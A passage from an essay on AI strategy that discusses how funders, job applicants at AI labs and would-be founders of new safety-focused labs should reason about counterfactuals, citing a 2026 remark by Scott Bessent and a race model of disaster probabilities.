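A funder still has to decide what to hold fixed. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. He was treating China's behaviour as given, much as Altman treated the arrival of AI as given in 2015. If Bessent is right, money spent on slowing American companies may do little good. But a funder could also pay for talks between American and Chinese researchers to try to change China's behaviour.

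Someone deciding whether to join a lab has a similar problem, but instead of the next best grant, they have to consider what the next applicant would do in the job and what else they could do themselves. They could think that founding OpenAI was a disaster and still take a job there protecting its models from theft, or think that founding Anthropic was a good idea and refuse to help it train bigger models. But a lab's past behavior is useful evidence about what it will do next. If a company promised its safety team computing power and didn't deliver it, an applicant to that team should expect less from the job.

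The past matters most to someone who wants to start another lab for the sake of safety, because they would be repeating the founders' decision in a more crowded field. In the race model, adding a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from 80 to 83 per cent, under the same conditions in which adding a second raises it from zero to 50. So even someone who thinks OpenAI did great harm by challenging Google might expect a new lab to do much less harm, though with five companies already competing, it might not do much good either.
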